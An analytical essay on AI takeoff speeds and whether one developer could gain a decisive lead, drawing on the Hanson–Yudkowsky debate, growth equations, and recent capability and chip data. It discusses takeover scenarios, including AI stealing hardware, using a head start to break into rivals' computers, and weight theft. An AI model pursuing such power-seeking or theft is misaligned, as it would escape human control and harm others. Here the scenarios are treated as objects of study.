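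The next day, in *Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky turned to loops that had failed to take off. An optimizing compiler translates code into machine instructions and makes them run faster. Suppose a compiler makes itself 20% faster, and the extra speed gives it time to find more shortcuts. The next version will be 24% faster than the original, the one after that 24.8% faster, and the total gain will never pass 25%. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so k is 0.2.

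EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, was more ambitious. It used rules of thumb, including rules for changing its own rules. It became champion of the war game Traveller without having played a human before. It still ran out of improvements, even though Lenat helped prune its rules. Yudkowsky thought it searched too slowly because it lacked insight. One reader replied that human insights run out in the same way.

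Yudkowsky gave a similar explanation for Engelbart's failure to take over the world. He wrote that a computer might give its user a 10% advantage on various problems, but people still had to do the rest of the work, and a mouse doesn't design better mice. He thought things might have gone differently if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. He developed the argument on 26 November in *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*. According to a later summary on the forum LessWrong, he argued that the mouse made people more productive without making them much better at finding further gains in productivity.

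By December he was going further. He argued, according to the forum's summary of *Recursive Self-Improvement*, that a process good at improving other processes will either stall or explode when turned on itself, and is extremely unlikely to produce progress at a human pace. In *Hard Takeoff*, posted on 2 December, he expected a jump around the time AIs became able to do AI theory, and thought a slow takeoff would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. He also wrote that no mathematics could predict the path, because it would include jumps, bottlenecks and lucky finds.

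A reader objected that these claims are hard to reconcile. Someone who can't do the mathematics doesn't know what will happen, so they shouldn't call the middle course unlikely. The objection seems right. A k close to 1 would be a coincidence if every value were equally likely, but the world economy has grown at a roughly steady rate for many decades.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered that recursion is ordinary. In a comment on *Recursion, Magic*, he asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one in 1950, even at making better computer tools. He wrote that many important innovations let people deliberately improve something they previously had to accept as it was, and that each one makes it easier to improve everything else. Yet growth rates have changed very rarely. Hanson asked why only changes to the mind should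 count as recursive.

Yudkowsky replied that he was interested in the part of an improvement that goes back into making still better tools, and that most office work contributes nothing to this. He doubted that computer science would be far behind without the mouse, since some programmers still preferred Emacs, an old text editor that can be used without one.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, posted on 5 December, he compared the ordinary economy to a friend who buys a $10,000 bond, spends the $500 it pays each year, and believes he has discovered compound interest. After 50 years the friend will have spent $25,000 and still own the $10,000 bond. If he had reinvested every payment at the same rate, he would have about $115,000. One commenter applied the idea to Intel, and doubted that the company would progress much more slowly if it had to design chips on clusters of ten-year-old machines.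 If so, faster chips did little to speed up chip design.

Yudkowsky also told Hanson that most AIs would not take off, because a feedback loop can stay stuck for a very long time if its output is flat or bounded. His position is therefore more modest than "stall or explode" suggests, but it is also harder to test, because a loop that failed to take off would count as one of the many he expected to stall.

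Hanson's historical point best explains why no firm has taken over. A maker of machine tools buys from and sells to thousands of other firms, so the gains from each turn of the loop spread to them too. Yudkowsky accepted part of this, noting that Engelbart could not have kept much of the most interesting knowledge to himself. But no firm has been able to manufacture its own engineers. If an AI developer's systems did nearly all of its research, far more of the loop would run inside one company than it ever has at a toolmaker, so the record of past firms would be a weaker guide.

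### Two developers and a small gap

A simple equation shows how much depends on the strength of the feedback. Let A be the capability of a developer's AI, and suppose that it grows at this rate:

dA/dt = A^p

If p is 0, capability rises by the same amount every year. If p is 1, doubling the capability doubles its growth, as with compound interest. If p is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the leader starts at 1.1 and the follower at 1.0, and neither helps nor hinders the other. If A₀ is where a developer starts, the solutions are:

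- p = 0.5: A = (√A₀ + t/2)²
- p = 1: A = A₀·e^t
- p = 2: A = 1/(1/A₀ − t)

| p | Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 36.6 | 36.0 | 1.02 | 0.098 |
| 1 | 10 | 24,229 | 22,026 | 1.10 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 110 | 10 | 11 | 0.091 |

With weak feedback, the 10% lead shrinks to under 2%. When p is 1, the lead stays at 10%. When p is 2, the leader's capability goes to infinity at t = 0.91, when the follower's has only reached 11, and the follower's goes to infinity at t = 1.

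The lag stays constant in all three cases because both developers pass through the same levels at the same speeds. It equals the time the follower needed to get from 1.0 to 1.1. Similarly, two cars on the same roller coaster pass every point on the track the same number of seconds apart, but the distance between them is much greater on the drop than on the climb.

If the unit of time is a year, the follower is about five weeks behind in every row of the table. Whether that lead is trivial or overwhelming depends on how fast capability is growing. While growth is exponential, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is 2^(lag / doubling time). If the follower is three months behind, the leader is 19% more capable when capability doubles every year, but about 90 times as capable when it doubles every two weeks.

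This assumes both developers follow the same equation, which is no longer true when there is cumulative advantage. Suppose p is 1 but the leader's extra income lets it grow 20% faster than the follower. By t = 10, the ratio rises from 1.1 to 8.1, and the lag from 0.1 to 2.1. In this model, recursive self-improvement changes how much a given lag matters, while cumulative advantage makes the lag longer. If the follower can copy some of the leader's work, the lag gets shorter.

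### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky (2013) went back to the subject in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asked what return an AI would get from investing its thinking in better software, faster computers or more computers. He now described three outcomes along a spectrum and gave the argument for each, including those he disagreed with.

If k is below 1, the result is a "fizzle". This could happen if each equal gain takes exponentially more work, so that an AI that invests w units of work gets back only log(w). An investment of 1,000 then returns 6.908. Adding that to the original investment raises the return to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. Under these conditions, a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only slightly more than one.

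If k is slightly above 1, the result is "combustion", in which AI gradually does more of the thinking in the economy and growth speeds up, but no single system contributes much compared with everyone else. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. If k is far above 1, the result is an "explosion", in which an AI rewrites its software, or buys or steals more hardware, and improves enormously before it needs a new chip factory.

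Yudkowsky based his case for an intelligence explosion partly on human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from earlier hominids to *Homo erectus*, so better brains don't seem to have become exponentially harder to produce. He called this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. He pointed out that people had gained compound returns from farming, science and computers without being able to reinvest them in larger or faster brains, as an AI could. That is a good reason to expect AI to grow faster than we have, but it doesn't show how much faster, because different things may be difficult for natural selection and for engineers.

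According to the report, about 0.6% of the neutrons in Fermi's reactor came late, from the slow decay of fragments of split atoms. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the neutrons released immediately had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. The same k can therefore produce growth more than a thousand times faster if each turn of the loop is shorter.

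### When ideas get harder to find

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks such arguments come nowhere near supporting the growth they predict. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he emphasizes that an intelligence explosion needs fast growth to continue while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. Many things grow quickly for a while and then slow down. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to the world's population that would have reached infinity by 2026, but population growth slowed.

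Like Hanson in 1998, Thorstad argued that research gets harder once people have made the easy discoveries, and he gave figures for drugs and computer chips. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Chips doubled in capacity about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18, so companies had to spend far more on research to keep up that pace.

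The same chip record can support the opposite conclusion. At one doubling every two years, capacity doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of capacity. The research group Forethought gives the same figure in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) and uses it to argue that a loop in which AI designs chips would probably speed up.

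A growth equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 shows how both readings can be true. The philosopher Toby Ord sets it out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026):

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for effort wasted when many people work on the same problems at once. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is positive, the exponent on A is below 1, so with a fixed number of researchers, the percentage growth rate of A falls as A rises, which is what Thorstad expects.

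Now suppose that the researchers are AI systems and that A is how efficiently they use computing power. A fixed stock of chips C can run C·A of them, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent on A is now above 1 whenever λ is greater than β. Progress can therefore accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, if each improvement adds research labor faster than it adds difficulty. In steady growth, λ/β is the number of doublings of output per doubling of research input, and the loop accelerates if this number is above 1. So Thorstad's evidence that β is positive doesn't settle whether progress will accelerate. His doubt about whether fast growth can last is harder to answer, because the equation assumes that λ and β stay constant as A rises.

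### Three loops inside AI development

Forethought divides the feedback into three loops. In the software loop, AI improves the methods for training and running AI. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips and the factories that make them. Forethought measures the room for growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it.

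| Loop | Main delay | Rough chance that it accelerates alone | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print chips | 65% | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10⁵ times, using energy on Earth |

The odds leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war, and Forethought describes them as very rough. The loop most likely to accelerate is also the slowest. Which loop accelerates also affects who would get ahead. A single developer that owns enough chips could run the software loop by itself. Better chips require companies in several countries, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so some of the gains would go to them. Hanson called this factor interdependence.

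For software, Forethought's central estimate is 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of research input, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Progress slows after an initial boost at the low end of that range and accelerates sharply at the high end. Even at the central estimate, the leader's advantage depends on the individual values of λ and β, not just their ratio. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent p in the two-developer example is 1.1. A leader that started 10% ahead will then be about four times ahead when its software has improved a trillionfold. If λ is 1 and β is 0.83, the ratio is still 1.2, but the leader will be about 400 times ahead at the same point.

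An explosion could also happen in stages. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold before progress slows. Chips and factories later drive a slower acceleration. A developer that dominated the software stage might then depend on firms it couldn't replace.

### The time it takes to go around

The equations above treat AI as improving continuously, but in practice developers train a model, use it to help build the next one, and repeat. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the "generation time" and shows that it determines how explosive growth can get.

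If p is 2 but each developer improves in separate rounds, adding A² to its capability each time, the follower goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. The leader goes from 1.1 to 2.3, 7.6, 66, 4,436 and about 19.7 million. After five rounds the leader's capability is about six times the follower's, up from 1.1 times at the start. But neither developer's capability becomes infinite, and the follower's next model is always better than the leader's current one.

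Ord proves that growth in rounds can reach infinity in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time, so the rounds must get shorter quickly enough. Rounds lasting a year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on all fit into two years, but rounds lasting a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on take infinitely long in total, so growth can't reach infinity in a finite time however much each round adds. In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a case in which the rounds do shorten quickly enough. If the researchers are AIs running on the chips they improve, and the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings take four years in all.

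Ord doubts that developers can shorten the generation time indefinitely. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips may take decades, and improving the training of a large model takes months. An AI can redesign the software tools around itself in seconds, but these tools account for only a small part of its capability, so the gains would probably run out soon. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up as machines took over research, then settle at a faster exponential rate, and finally level off near some ceiling.

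If two developers a fixed time apart followed this path, the ratio between them would grow while growth was speeding up, stay constant once growth settled at the faster rate, and shrink as both approached the ceiling. The most dangerous time for a lagging rival might therefore be short. However, Ord warned that recursion would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, and that progress could be dangerously fast even if the growth curve never became vertical. If AI made research ten times faster, a five-week lag would equal nearly a year of progress at the old pace.

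### Loops that run through several developers

Mikhail Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, looked for the equivalent of Fermi's k. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defined a reproduction number:

R = χ·a/σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment and gets into the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later cycles if R is above 1, and its effects fade if R is below 1. Burtsev reports that Cunningham and colleagues independently derived a closely related threshold for self-sustaining acceleration using elasticities, economists' measure of how much one quantity changes in response to another.

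In the basic model, extra money, researchers or computing power speed up progress without changing R. A rich developer can progress quickly while its loop remains too weak to sustain itself, and a poorer one can cross the threshold without anyone noticing at first. The model therefore distinguishes cumulative advantage from recursive self-improvement, although Burtsev notes that more computing power could also raise R if it strengthened the feedback. The length of a development cycle also limits the speed. With an R of 1.5 and a half-year cycle, the extra gains can double no faster than about every ten months, however much research a developer does.

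Feedback below the threshold can still speed up AI progress considerably. In an illustrative simulation by Burtsev, AI took 96 years to become far superhuman without any feedback, and about 22 years less with weak feedback that kept R below 1 throughout. R eventually fell below 1 in every run because he assumed a fixed limit to what the current kind of AI could achieve and made progress harder near that limit. A major scientific breakthrough could move the limit and start another period of acceleration.

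Burtsev's most interesting result for the question of a single winner is that several developers can together sustain a process of improvement that none could sustain alone. Suppose there are two labs, and an improvement at either one leads to 0.7 further improvements at the same lab and 0.4 at the other. Each improvement then leads to 1.1 more across both labs, which is enough to keep the process going, while 0.7 at a single lab is not. Something similar may explain how an economy can keep growing for centuries while no firm in it grows explosively, which was Hanson's point in 2008.

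It also complicates Hanson's advice to share information to keep competitors close together, because sharing may push the whole group over the threshold. In another of Burtsev's simulations, labs that shared freely put in 20% less research effort than secretive labs, yet went from human-level to far superhuman AI in 2.8 years rather than 6.1. Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so they aren't forecasts. People who worry about domination may still prefer sharing, but those who worry that society will have too little time to react have a reason to hesitate.

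### Measuring the feedback

Fast progress does not by itself show that recursive self-improvement is under way. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, by multiplying yearly factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for greater investment, and 3 for more efficient algorithms. Investment accounts for about 38% of the doublings, and that growth might continue for a while even if AI did no research. People may also have done most of the work behind the better algorithms.

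Genewein and colleagues think AI plausibly already improves the training data for later models. They expect obstacles to turn any explosive growth into an S-shaped curve, but consider it unknown when those obstacles will start to slow growth.

According to Burtsev, existing tests measure parts of the loop but don't show how much an improvement in AI's research ability speeds up later AI development. In some tests, AI agents do machine-learning engineering or reproduce published research. A lab's agents could do much better on these tests without the lab progressing any faster, if its staff had no time to check the results or too few chips to run the experiments. To estimate R, someone would have to follow improvements through several development cycles and separate their effects from those of extra money and people.

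The choice of scale causes another problem, which Ord illustrates with chess. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual measure of playing strength. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which they have improved exponentially. A lead that stays constant in Elo points is a growing gap on the more basic scale. The lag is the same on both, since a follower reaches the leader's old level on the same day on either scale. Lag is therefore more trustworthy than the ratio of two scores, but as the two-developer example shows, it doesn't measure how much the lead is worth.

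Some scales can even reach infinity without much changing. One popular measure, from the evaluation group METR, is the length of the tasks an AI can complete reliably, based on how long they take a person. Ord notes that an infinite score would mean perfect reliability on tasks of that kind. The system might still be bad at learning from experience or at original work.

Early measurements also can't establish where a loop will end up. Ord points out that if an AI's capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, growth would keep speeding up but capability would stay finite at every date. Someone who saw only those early figures could easily conclude that capability was heading for infinity. Ord sees strong returns over a limited range as some evidence of an explosion, but he also wants to know how those returns are changing and how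 much further developers can shorten the loop. He suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

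## How far ahead a leader can get

Feedback can make a short lead very valuable, but a developer first has to get ahead and then keep its rivals from catching up. According to Hanson, that depends mostly on how easily information leaks, how far developers share standards, how much they rely on each other and on the same suppliers, and how much progress comes in large jumps. Hanson thought these factors would keep AI developers fairly close together. Yudkowsky expected them to share less, need fewer suppliers and gain more from single insights.

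### A factory that needs nobody

Yudkowsky wrote about suppliers in *Total Nano Domination* (27 November 2008). He started with nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, because he found it much easier to understand than AI. He pointed out that someone like Engelbart has to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a power company, so better software doesn't get him better chips or cheaper power. A molecular factory that could turn its surroundings into solar cells and copies of itself would need neither company, which Yudkowsky described as swallowing the supply chain. Each improvement would help the factory's owner make the next one without waiting for outside suppliers.

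Yudkowsky was willing to believe that nanotechnology might arrive gradually, without giving any country or company a sudden advantage. Suppose one of 100 groups builds self-copying machines a week before the others. Yudkowsky cited a calculation by the nanotechnology researcher Rob Freitas that some such machines could spread across the Earth in two days. But their owner would still need weapons or surveillance to govern anyone, and somebody would have to design those. Self-copying would also develop by degrees. A machine that makes 99% of its own parts may still need an expensive computer chip for each copy, so an owner with a thousand chips can build only a thousand machines. Meanwhile, other countries would have machines nearly as good, as well as their old nuclear missiles.

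Yudkowsky thought a close race would be more worrying once machines could do research. Suppose one team gets a software copy of a human brain working a day before its rivals do, running at 10,000 times human speed. The copy would get more than a year of thinking time in an hour, and 27 years in a day. Yudkowsky imagined it using the first hour to become ten times faster still. If the first copies ran at a hundredth of human speed, a one-day lead would give them about 15 minutes of thinking time.

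Hanson asked whether the leading team would have to out-produce all the others in much less than a day. Yudkowsky replied that the team might need only a cubic meter of advanced computers and a megawatt of electricity. The scenario therefore depends on very powerful computers existing before anyone has the software to make full use of them. One reader objected that if intelligence has an upper limit, a team with a 30-minute head start will reach it only 30 minutes before the others. Another answered that the team could spend those 30 minutes breaking into its rivals' computers.

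Yudkowsky thought trade could keep such a race stable. He wrote that if most of the research a group uses comes from outside, a 50% advantage in its own research won't build up much. Suppose a lab gets 90% of its yearly progress from outside and 10% from its own research. If its researchers become 50% more productive, its progress rises by 5%, compared with 50% if it did all the research itself.

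### Hanson on self-sufficiency

Hanson answered by reposting parts of *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999), which argued that people who write about the future expect far too much autarky, or self-sufficiency. He thought we find it natural to imagine self-sufficient factories and colonies because our bodies make most of what they need, as did the small tribes our distant ancestors lived in. But the modern world got rich because places specialize and trade. A self-sufficient colony would be easier to build in Antarctica than in space, yet hardly anyone wants to build one there.

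Hanson made the same point about nanotechnology with numbers from the time. Manufacturing cost about 15% of economic output, and the equipment for it about 5%, so free equipment would save only that 5%. To make the rest of manufacturing cheap as well, a factory would have to handle its own quality control, waste and errors, which he thought would take far better AI than anyone had.

Hanson argued that one small group could take over the world only if there were a field in which progress depended only on advances within the field and a few researchers could keep producing those advances at will. Success in that field alone would also have to be enough to dominate everything else. He wrote that the world "has not yet seen a technology fitting this description". He accepted that self-sufficiency was physically possible, but argued that small groups that trade with everyone would stay far more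 capable than those that don't.

According to the forum's summary of *Whither Manufacturing?*, he added in December 2008 that nanotechnology gave no general reason to expect a boom in local production. The Seasteading Institute's *Local production (not always)* quotes him as saying that people had learned too much from the personal computer, and that computing itself was becoming less local.

This is a good argument against an isolated project, but a project can keep secrets without being isolated. One reader thought the real issue was companies like Google, which use what the rest of the world produces but don't share everything they build. Today's leading AI developers buy chips, read published research and sell access to their models while keeping many of their methods private. Their dependence on others slows them down only if those others can refuse to deal with them or also help their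 rivals.

### Few large choices or many small ones

A company that trades with everyone might still get far ahead with one very good idea. The earlier example of products that depend on 4 choices or 100 follows a general rule. Suppose quality is the sum of k equal, independent choices, each adding 1/k if the team gets it right and subtracting 1/k if not, with even odds. Quality then lies between −1 and 1, and the variances of the choices, 1/k² each, add up:

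variance = k × 1/k² = 1/k

standard deviation = 1/√k

The standard deviation is 0.5 with 4 choices and 0.1 with 100. If ten teams each face 4 choices, there is a 35% chance that exactly one team gets them all right, and that team will lead its nearest rival by at least 0.5, a quarter of the range. With 100 choices, the best of ten teams will lead the runner-up by only about 0.05 on average, the value of two or three choices.

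But a lead that depends on one idea is also easy to lose, because an employee who changes jobs can quickly explain it to a rival. A lead made up of many small improvements takes much longer to copy. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It was a big idea, but it didn't keep Google ahead of everyone else, because anyone could read the paper, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

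A developer would therefore need a big idea and a way to keep it secret. Hanson later argued that very lumpy advances, techniques that improve a broad range of abilities, and powerful techniques that stay secret within one project for a long time are each quite rare. A technique with all three properties would be rarer still. If one technique in ten had each property, and the properties were independent, one in a thousand would have all three.

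### Architecture or content

Yudkowsky expected the big ideas in AI to be about architecture, the basic design of a mind, rather than content, everything the mind has learned. He also thought that differences in architecture would stop AIs from sharing content. If two such AIs each formed a concept of an apple, he argued, they would in effect be thinking in different languages. He noted that AI programmers at the time rarely imported ready-made knowledge from other programs.

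Hanson disagreed in "Shared AI Wins", a post of 6 December 2008 in the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky. He wrote that new technologies start out in a wide variety of styles, such as steam-powered cars and mail delivered through air tubes, before most makers settle on one. Visionaries work on incompatible designs, but commercial developers try much harder to follow standards and share. He defended Cyc, Lenat's project to give a computer a huge store of common-sense knowledge. He called it "pure fantasy" to think that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture.

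Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby gets raw data. Hanson answered that it does, but its genes also influence which patterns it looks for, and its parents point out useful ones and tell it many things. He thought an AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage".

The next day Yudkowsky compared AI researchers to alchemists who memorized things to do with acid because they didn't know chemistry existed. He made fun of people who hoped to solve AI by hitting it with "a really big rock", such as by raising money for a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and running the most advanced neural networks on it. Hanson replied that some systems are just a mass of details, and that nobody can master them without mastering the details.

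Neither Hanson's nor Yudkowsky's position has held up completely. Developers train language models mostly on huge amounts of ordinary text without first entering a store of common-sense facts, which is much closer to what Hanson called a fantasy than to Cyc. But people wrote most of that text, so the models inherited a lot of human content. Developers also got much further with the big rock than Yudkowsky's comparison suggests. And the barrier between architectures has turned out to be fairly low, because a model can learn from another model's written answers even if the two work differently inside.

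### The debate of June 2011

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in person in June 2011 at a private event at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that, compared to the farming and industrial revolutions, "intelligence explosion first-movers will quickly control a ...". Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. The audience favored Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate, and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it.

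In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson put "won" in quotation marks and wrote that the result probably revealed little about him, since contrarians usually win such debates. The total also fell from 85 votes to 65. Yudkowsky lost 13 votes and Hanson lost seven, but those totals don't show how many people changed sides. One commenter in the thread *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* reported that, according to the recording, more people were undecided at the end.

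Hanson thought the disagreement came down to how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. Yudkowsky argued that some must be very powerful, partly because humans have completely dominated chimpanzees, their close relatives. Hanson attributed this dominance to culture. He argued that culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough of it, and that language and free hands got humans past that point. Chimpanzees could neither copy human culture nor contribute to it, so they gained nothing from humans getting it first.

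Yudkowsky also pointed out that people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, which might mean that some people have a better general design. Hanson saw little reason to think so, because a difference in brain chemistry could have the same effect. When Yudkowsky pointed out that people make many errors in reasoning, Hanson answered that any mind has to trade accuracy against speed and use of resources.

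To support his view, Hanson cited research on innovation, which he said had found that most of the value comes from many small improvements. Lenat had concluded from EURISKO that AI mainly lacked content. IBM's Watson, which had just beaten the champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, succeeded by combining many small contributions. Hanson expected that superintelligent machines would exist one day, but that their abilities would come mainly from content and computing power.

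Yudkowsky said in the debate that he wasn't very afraid of government AI projects. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, a 2013 LessWrong essay, reports that he thought the problem required good methods and a few very good researchers with the freedom to explore, and couldn't be solved by adding "warm bodies" or "warm computers". The essay argues that people give lone geniuses too much credit, and that building the atomic bomb took more than 100,000 people. A commenter thought the easiest way to build human-level AI was to use a lot of people and computing power, as Google or China might, until a clumsy system started improving itself by accident. That comment describes the AI industry of the 2020s much better than Yudkowsky's remark does.

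### Go and the case for steady progress

The argument resumed after AlphaGo Zero, a program by Google's DeepMind, learned in 2017 to play Go better than any human by playing against itself. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?*, Hanson quoted Yudkowsky's claim that the program was strong evidence against Hanson's view. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson expected AI to progress slowly because it had to duplicate all the work of human civilization, and AlphaGo Zero had skipped that work. Hanson replied that one big advance in AI shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how advances are distributed, just as one big earthquake shouldn't much change estimates for earthquakes. He said two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

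Hanson seems right about the statistics, at least if people already have a good estimate of how often big advances happen. Go is also an unusually easy game to learn without human knowledge, because a program can play millions of games and get a clear result from each, but it can't practice running a hospital that way.

AI Impacts, a research group that has looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology, interviewed Robin Hanson in 2019. According to the group's *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that academic progress isn't lumpy in any field when measured by citations per paper, and that innovation is mostly many small advances with an occasional bigger one. This is useful evidence about typical research, but it doesn't settle the dispute, which is about whether an unusual advance could give one project a decisive lead.

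Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?*, also from 2019, discusses an older fear of concentration. Marx and Engels expected that a monopolist would come to dominate each industry and that these monopolists would then merge into a few giant firms. Many people found this plausible, and many still do.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes Hanson's side of the 2008 debate as the idea that each invention leads to another, as gears led to the steam engine and then to railroads. By 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano was defending steady progress against Yudkowsky. Christiano noted that Go programs had improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year from 1980 to 2015, and that people had put much less effort into them than into chess programs. A rich newcomer can jump ahead in a neglected field, but this should be harder in a field where several rich companies are already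 spending heavily.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that during the 2010s deep learning had scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than his arguments to Hanson had suggested. He took this as a warning that events can be more extreme than his most confident predictions.

### The gaps today

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

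These figures appear to count models, not companies. If three successive top models come from one company and each leads for seven weeks, the company has led for 21 weeks. But if a rival's model takes the lead after seven weeks, the rival was at most seven weeks behind in public releases, because it took that long to pass the old leader.

The top scores on Epoch AI's index were also close together in September 2026. Epoch's page *Jaeho Lee*, which lists one researcher's work, gives 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra set a record in mathematics but didn't lead in software engineering, so the best model depended on the task. Epoch changed the index's statistical method in November, which is another reason to give little weight to a two-point difference.

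Open-weight models show how far behind the leader everyone else might be. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model at cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. If the gap is similar in other fields, a company that has never trained a model can download one about half a year behind the best.

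### How a lead leaks away

Rivals can copy an AI developer's work in several ways. In distillation, they train their own model on the answers of the developer's model. This copies much of the model's behavior without its weights, but the copy may do well on familiar questions and badly on unusual ones. Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model. A trillion weights at one byte each make a one-terabyte file, which a fast office connection of one gigabit per second can send in a little over two hours.

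A rival that only copies the leader's models will stay behind, because a stolen model doesn't come with the knowledge of how to make the next one. Hiring the leader's researchers may let a rival overtake the leader, since they bring some of that knowledge with them. Someone who remembers which experiments failed can save a new employer months of work, even without taking any documents.

A determined state might keep its secrets much longer than a company could. In the thread on the 2011 debate, one commenter pointed to the four years between the first American and Soviet nuclear tests and argued that this would be a very long time for an AI to improve itself. The commenter acknowledged that software is easier to steal. According to the comment, Hanson regarded the American bomb project as a wartime anomaly and noted that past efforts to restrict encryption and supercomputers hadn't worked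 for long. Four years is about 30 times as long as the median model now stays at the top of Epoch's index.

### Who has the chips

A rival can obtain a leader's secrets more easily than its computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The estimate compares individual sites, and a company can own many, but a rival that learns every secret of a leading model may still lack the chips to train a better one.

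Some buyers get around this by smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade records can differ because of errors or because goods pass through several countries, so the gap suggests smuggling but doesn't prove it.

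Even the richest developers are far from able to make everything they need, as Hanson's essay on autarky would lead us to expect. In 2025, AI chip production was limited by advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and by the supply of a fast kind of memory called HBM, rather than by the processors themselves, according to a March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. An AI developer might design a much better processor and still have to wait for the memory.

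A chip shortage that keeps developers level one year may be gone the next, though, because supply can grow quickly. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026. Those chips had twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments.

### What public rankings miss

Rankings like Epoch's compare models that the public can use, but a developer may be using a better one inside the company. If the delay is the time between finishing a model and releasing it, then:

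true lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

The lag between public releases matches the true lag only if the leader and the follower wait equally long before releasing their models. Suppose a follower seems to be two months behind. If the leader waits six months and the follower waits one, the true lag is seven months. If the follower waits six months and the leader waits one, the follower is really three months ahead.

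Most developers have good reason to release their models quickly, since they need customers to pay for the chips. That could change if a model became worth more for doing research than as a product. A company in that position might follow the UberTool plan and keep its best model for its own staff. It could then pull ahead while public rankings still showed it close to its competitors.

### Who has been right so far

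Hanson's expectations about competition have been more accurate. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's description of the scenario he doubted, in which a small team with very few resources finds one big innovation in AI architecture and its system quickly pulls ahead. Nothing like this has happened. The leading developers are big companies that buy huge amounts of computing power, and most of them have used variations on a published design. Their rivals have usually caught up within months.

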